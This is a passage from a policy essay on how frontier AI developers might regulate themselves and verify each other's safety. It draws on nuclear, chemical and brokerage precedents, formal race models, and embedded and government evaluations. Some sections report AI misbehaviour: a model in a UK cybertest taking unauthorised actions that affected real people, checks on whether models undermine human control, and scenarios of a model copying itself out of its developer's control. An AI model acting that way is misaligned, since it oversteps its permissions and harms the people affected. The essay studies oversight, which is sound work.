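The developers continued without the government, and in mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, with no government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier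 AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. None of the companies appears to have announced a launch by early December.

The private version is still modeled on FINRA but lacks the legal backing that gives FINRA most of its power. Hassabis's body could eventually have kept a model out of the American market, because the law would have required developers to pass its tests. The Standards Authority hasn't set out any enforcement powers. Unless Congress or a state gives it some, a developer whose model fails a test could presumably release it anyway.

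### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord commits the companies to four layers of control. In early December, Stan (2026) reported the first deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

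| Layer | Its job | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use | Publish a roadmap by 31 December, have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Check the same things independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
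| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, Infosecurity Magazine reports. But the accord is voluntary. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties, National Law Review points out. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what auditors must test or whether anyone must publish their reports, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

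Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the companies can't really police each other, because each auditor reports to the company that hired it. A rival can find out that OpenAI has an auditor, but not what the auditor found. If one developer can't see whether another is racing, it can't retaliate, and the other's promise gives it little reason to be careful.

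The accord could still be useful. An internal team and a board committee make it harder for a chief executive to ignore a known danger, and they create records that a court or regulator could later demand. The administration's AI task force met the companies to settle the deadlines, so officials will at least notice if a company misses one. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was suspicious of antitrust exemptions, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting. His involvement may reassure companies that they can discuss common safety controls without the FTC suing them.

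LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The accord suggests that turning the commitments into law "over time" may make sense. If Congress did that, the four layers would be a reasonable starting point, but it would have to add rules on who appoints the auditors and what happens when they find a serious problem.

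The Dumfries House Principles are weaker still. King Charles launched these ten principles on 4 December, after discussions with AI companies that began at a Scottish country house in September. They include human control of AI, honesty by design, and international agreement on red lines such as AI that copies itself without permission. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Reports differ on whether the companies signed them. LaCasse refers to signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed. Whether they signed makes little practical difference, because the principles have no reporting requirements or penalties. Their main value may be political, since the British government wants a global AI agreement at the G20 summit it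 will host in November 2027.

### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

The best precedent for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all the others.

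INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and managers on loan from other companies, who spend about two weeks watching how people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but tells the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade and think the plant endangers them.

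Financial incentives add to the pressure from embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every other company can owe more than $150 million toward the cost for each reactor it runs.

Even this was not always enough. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem much earlier than the NRC, but it couldn't make the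 company fix it until the NRC closed the plant.

Plant safety improved greatly in this period. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and there were no American plants outside INPO to compare with. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been building up for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

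Copying INPO would be harder in AI. Most power companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company couldn't use what he learned to take their customers. INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which suggests that some rivalry is tolerable. But AI developers compete directly on the methods an inspector would need to see. Musk has proposed that developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers may find it easier to accept embedded evaluators who don't work for a rival.

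Developers are also less exposed to each other's accidents. No law makes Anthropic pay for an accident caused by OpenAI, and a customer who loses faith in one chatbot can move to another. A catastrophe would probably hurt all of them, but a moderate accident might help the rivals of the company responsible.

### Chemicals: codes without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar motive but designed a weaker programme. In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Every member had to promise to follow them. For years, though, members assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel anyone for failing to comply.

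Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on factories' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They compared each factory with others of a similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than those that didn't, and after joining they reduced their pollution more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies with poor records can join for the good publicity and change very little.

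Dirtier companies might have improved slowly anyway, so this comparison doesn't prove that the programme made them worse. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences in who joined. They estimated that members' factories produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable factories outside the programme. But their companion study found that Responsible Care made accidents roughly two thirds less likely.

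One explanation for the difference is that an explosion hurts the company and puts the whole industry in the news, while routine pollution mostly hurts other people and attracts little attention. If so, an AI industry body would be best at preventing visible accidents that embarrass the whole industry, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers. It would be worse at preventing racing between developers, which is profitable until something goes wrong, and problems that outsiders can't see, such as rushed internal testing.

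The association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems. The planned Standards Authority would apparently use certified auditors from the start. This is a clear improvement on the early years of Responsible Care, if a bad audit has consequences.

### Stockbrokers: private rules with public force

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, imposes fines and can bar people from the industry. American law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

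Firms can't stay out of FINRA or ignore its penalties, which solves two of the problems that weaken voluntary bodies. But this doesn't guarantee that FINRA will be strict. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it didn't label any, although the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

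Brokers' disciplinary records suggest the same weakness. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA makes misconduct visible by publishing these records, but many offenders keep working.

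FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving more board seats to public members than to industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. It also compares developers paying for their own evaluation with banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

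FINRA also depends on the SEC for legal reasons. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. If Congress made membership of the Standards Authority compulsory, it would almost certainly have to put the Authority under a public agency's supervision.

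### What the precedents say about the current plans

| Body | Can a company stay out? | Who checks? | Most serious consequence | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Hardly, because it needs the insurance | INPO staff and people from other companies | Loss of insurance, or the NRC closes the plant | NRC |
| Responsible Care, early years | Yes | The company itself | Expulsion, which the association didn't use | None enforcing the codes |
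| FINRA | Not if it serves the public | FINRA | Loss of the right to do business | SEC |
| Hassabis's proposal | Only at first, unless it avoids the US market | The standards body | Loss of the US market | US government |
| Standards Authority | Apparently | Perhaps certified auditors | Not set out | None |
| White House accord | Yes | An auditor the company hires | None stated | None named |

INPO and, to a lesser extent, FINRA support the case for self-regulation, while most of the evidence on Responsible Care counts against it. The two more successful bodies used inspectors who didn't work for the company they were inspecting, and a public regulator could put that company out of business. On both points, the precedents favour Hassabis's original proposal over the private plan that replaced it. The Standards Authority has no public regulator behind it and no declared way to punish a member,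 so for now it looks more like Responsible Care.

That could change without a new federal regulator. A state could require large developers to meet the authority's standards, and New York's new AI office can already write further rules. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that fails an audit. Nvidia signed the White House accord and could in principle refuse to sell chips to developers that break it, though it would lose revenue and might face an antitrust suit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. These bills could also help before they pass, because they make the threat of public regulation more believable.

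The Peach Bottom case is encouraging for divided authority. INPO knew more than the government but had less power, so together they achieved what neither had managed alone. But this worked because the NRC could act on its own evidence. If a public regulator relied entirely on the Standards Authority's test results, it would miss the same problems the Authority missed.

### Smaller developers and the argument from expertise

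Smaller developers worry that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves, a separate concern from the charge that those companies are forming a cartel. CNA reported that Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies choosing them.

Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this, since a start-up with a modest model would have nothing to submit. But once a smaller company reached the frontier, it would have to pass tests its rivals helped design, pay its share of the costs, and hand its unreleased model to a body those rivals fund. A company that publishes its models openly would have a further problem, because it can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. Companies that keep their models private might write rules that ignore or exploit that difference.

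Defenders of the plan reply that only the leading developers know enough to write good tests. There is a lot of truth in this. National Law Review notes that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also says that expertise is now concentrated in private companies. Government has struggled to build its own expertise. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months.

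But the argument justifies less than its supporters want. While measuring whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes technical skill, deciding how much of that ability is acceptable is a judgement about other people's safety, and developers have no special claim to make it. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the two, with industry paying for shared testing equipment and funders outside the industry paying for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The proposal seems sensible, though it depends on finding the outside money.

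There are also experts outside the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, and in October it offered to help the industry develop best practices without trying to impose them (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). INPO also drew on experts from outside the power companies. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine, and he brought in others from the nuclear navy, who knew reactors well and weren't in the business of selling electricity.

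The Standards Authority could also reserve as many board seats for smaller developers, such as Cohere, as for large ones. FINRA's board reserves three seats for small firms and three for large ones. The Authority could also let outside experts, rather than rivals, examine a newcomer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some control over the standards, but they could more easily convince regulators and courts that the body exists for safety.

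## Shared testing and what developers learn about each other

A developer that has promised to be careful needs to know whether its rivals are keeping the same promise. But an inspection may also show the developer how close a rival is to overtaking it, which could make the developer hurry. Two mathematical models of technology races help explain when information makes a race safer.

### A race in which safety costs speed

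*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

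A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up a little safety. If it is 10, precautions rarely decide the race.

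Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

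When *µ* and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams choose 0.2. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and more risks if it is weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions the narrower its lead over the second team. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams.

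| Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the third row, learning about each other doubles the danger. When teams know only their own capabilities, a high risk requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. When they know both teams' capabilities, a high risk only requires the teams to be close in capability, which happens more often. In the fourth row, the result is reversed, so even in this model openness is sometimes safer than secrecy.

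Extra teams usually raise the risk. With full enmity and *µ* at 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, and from 42% to 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

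### Why luck changes the answer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let luck partly decide which of two states wins. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). The number *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead results in victory.

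If two states are equally capable and know it, and enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, as in the earlier model | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 0% |

Cutting corners is tempting when it nearly guarantees victory, but hardly worth the risk when it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Close rivals that can see each other therefore quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. Under secrecy, a weak state that only suspects it is behind may keep cutting corners, but it would have less reason to if it knew it was far behind. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that.

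Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed them. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, accurate information sped up the competition, because the launch showed the Americans that a close rival had got ahead and they accelerated their own satellite programme. These cases don't test the theory, since they were chosen to illustrate it and the missile race was mainly a build-up of weapons, not a gamble on unsafe technology.

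Nobody has measured decisiveness for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is fast and predictable. In 2023 they warned against hype about rapid progress, because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That argument is much weaker in 2026, and frontier AI is probably now closer to the decisive race that Armstrong and colleagues described, which makes it riskier to publish how close the leaders are.

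Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a developer in third place can also cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's choices matter too, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is 1, and nobody knows any state's capabilities, each state's safety can fall by half.

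### Compliance and capability

In both models, the dangerous information is about capability (*c*), but a developer deciding whether to keep a promise mainly needs to know about its rival's precautions (*s*). Each race in the models happens once and without an agreement, so neither covers what happens when rivals can verify each other's precautions and respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that question to later work.

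The repeated version of the developers' game suggests that quick, reliable news about compliance could sustain cooperation even between developers that care very little about the future. If a breach takes two years to discover, an agreement holds only if each developer values next year's payoff at 71% or more of this year's. If an evaluator can reveal breaches within three months, about 6% is enough.

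Evidence that a developer is complying with an agreement often also reveals what its models can do. If developers agree to pause when a model fails a dangerous capability test, rivals can infer from a pause that the model has dangerous capabilities. An evaluator can reduce this leakage by publishing only whether the developer stayed within a limit. For example, it could confirm that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing power without disclosing how well the resulting model performed.

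*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact works without outside enforcement only in some circumstances. An AI developer that made such a pact would also be giving a competitor something valuable, which could raise antitrust questions of its own.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

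Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

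METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish.

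Anthropic tries to keep knowledge of its capabilities from spreading. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This precaution is sensible but could make it harder for METR to compare Anthropic's behaviour with that of its rivals.

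Developers are easier to compare when they are assessed in a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave the nonprofit access to its most capable internal models. Developers are more likely to trust a finding about a rival if the same people have applied the same standard to everyone.

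METR's later reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, so a rival that read only that version would have been too reassured.

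In November, METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This helps outsiders examine compliance, because they can ask whether the company acted when it should have.

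The same investigation estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. Legislators and the public have good reason to want the estimate, but a competitor could read it as a reason to hurry. Redactions made to protect trade secrets may leave in the facts most likely to intensify a race.

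Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner. METR also has no power to stop a training run, so its influence depends on others acting on what it publishes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described four agreements that were more limited than this.

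| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, approved staff only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second assessment not yet agreed |
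| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no publication of results on internal-only models |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can use some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the task. The company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

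Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also have confidential evidence removed from Apollo's reports. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal. The right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

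Many researchers think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

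Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But he points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment and asked to examine internal incidents. Mowshowitz also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise, and got no good answer.

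The lack of a check on commitments is the most serious gap for cooperation between developers. A rival wants to know whether OpenAI is keeping its promises everywhere, including where OpenAI would rather not be inspected. If a developer breaks a rule in one of ten large training runs, an inspector who picks a run at random has a 10% chance of choosing that one, but the chance may be zero if the developer picks. OpenAI's assessors may well find important problems with its models, but Anthropic won't learn much from their findings about whether OpenAI is racing.

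Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, developers who want to give fuller access would also need evaluators they trust to keep secrets from rivals, perhaps with legal penalties for leaks and long waits before an evaluator could join a competitor.

### Testing by governments

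Government institutes can test models without being paid by the companies that make them. In November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members, which did not include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

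In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. An AI system graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages reviewed them. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and the AI grader was less reliable in some languages than in others.

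Testing models that anyone can download helps governments agree on how to measure safety, and the work is easy to share because the models are public. For the same reason, it reveals little about whether the leading developers are complying with anything. Institutes need the developers' permission to test unreleased models, and they mostly arrange this separately rather than through the network.

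The American and British institutes have worked together most closely. They agreed to cooperate in April 2024. Both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October, examining its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. In 2025 they divided the work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The American institute, CAISI, looked for ways to hijack the agent and found two new security flaws, while the British one tested safeguards against biological misuse. Nothing obliges them to divide the work this way. Splitting it lets the same staff cover more dangers, but neither institute then checks for problems the other missed.

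Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic also investigated the same failure. The institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published an investigation.

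At that rate, testers would have had only about a 21% chance of seeing the problem in a single run, but about a 90% chance of seeing it in ten independent runs. The institute also let the model reach the internet, which caused some of the trouble the institute was meant to prevent. It no longer allows this by default. A government tester can create spillovers of its own, so other countries have an interest in how it runs its tests.

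### Agreeing on what to do after a failure

Test results are of limited use if nobody knows how others will respond to them. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Each organisation prepares too little because it bears the costs of slowing down or keeping staff in reserve, while the benefits are spread across society.

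Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, so that they are discovered in a practice exercise rather than an emergency. For instance, a developer might plan to have a cloud company shut down the escaped model at once, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order.

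The registry fits the distinction between compliance and capability fairly well, because a plan can show what a developer would do without revealing how close it is to needing to do it. The registry might also make cooperation easier to start. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly how much was needed. Developers are similarly unsure where the dangerous thresholds are. Knowing how others would react wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, but it would remove another source of doubt.

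Mengesha thinks coordination should begin before there is a global agreement. One country, a few developers, or the United States and Britain could start with a small set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. They would use compatible procedures so that their registries could connect later. One objection is that the least careful developers would stay out. Mengesha replies that even partial coordination reduces uncertainty among those who take part, and that starting with an imperfect arrangement is better than waiting for a perfect one.

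This is convincing for emergency planning, where a developer loses little by telling a cloud company whom to call. It is less convincing for limits on racing, because a careful group can lose its lead to those outside it. Participants might also file impressive plans they don't intend to follow. Mengesha recognises this danger and suggests that they post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. But deciding whether the conditions for acting had been met would again require an evaluator with good access.

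### Verification between the United States and China

These difficulties are greatest between rival states. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that China can't accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. It also sees no incentive for the United States to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically impossible for both countries now, and that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis.

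The objection to inspections is strong because anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model. But some inspections don't require access to the weights. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips record occasional snapshots of training, which inspectors could use to check whether a run had broken agreed rules without seeing the weights. Governments could also count chips or monitor the electricity that large data centres use. These methods would reveal more about compliance than about capability, though a rival could still learn from them roughly how much computing power a country had. They might also miss a hidden data centre.

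Chatham House's point about American incentives is more open to doubt. A treaty could restrain Chinese developers, which American law can't. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state that fears disaster takes fewer precautions when competing with a rival that fears it less, so an American government worried about safety should want to change China's behaviour as well as its own. The harder problem is that each government would have to believe the other's promise before it could do much to check it.

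Britain hopes to make progress without waiting for both. The National reported in December that Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in the month. Britain has much less computing power and far fewer developers than the United States or China, but it can offer an experienced testing institute.

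The G20 is a reasonable place to start because, unlike the network of institutes, it includes both the United States and China. A coalition could agree on how to report incidents, run joint tests and file emergency plans even if one of those countries stayed out. If both stayed out, its members could still learn very little about most frontier developers, even if they verified each other's promises perfectly.
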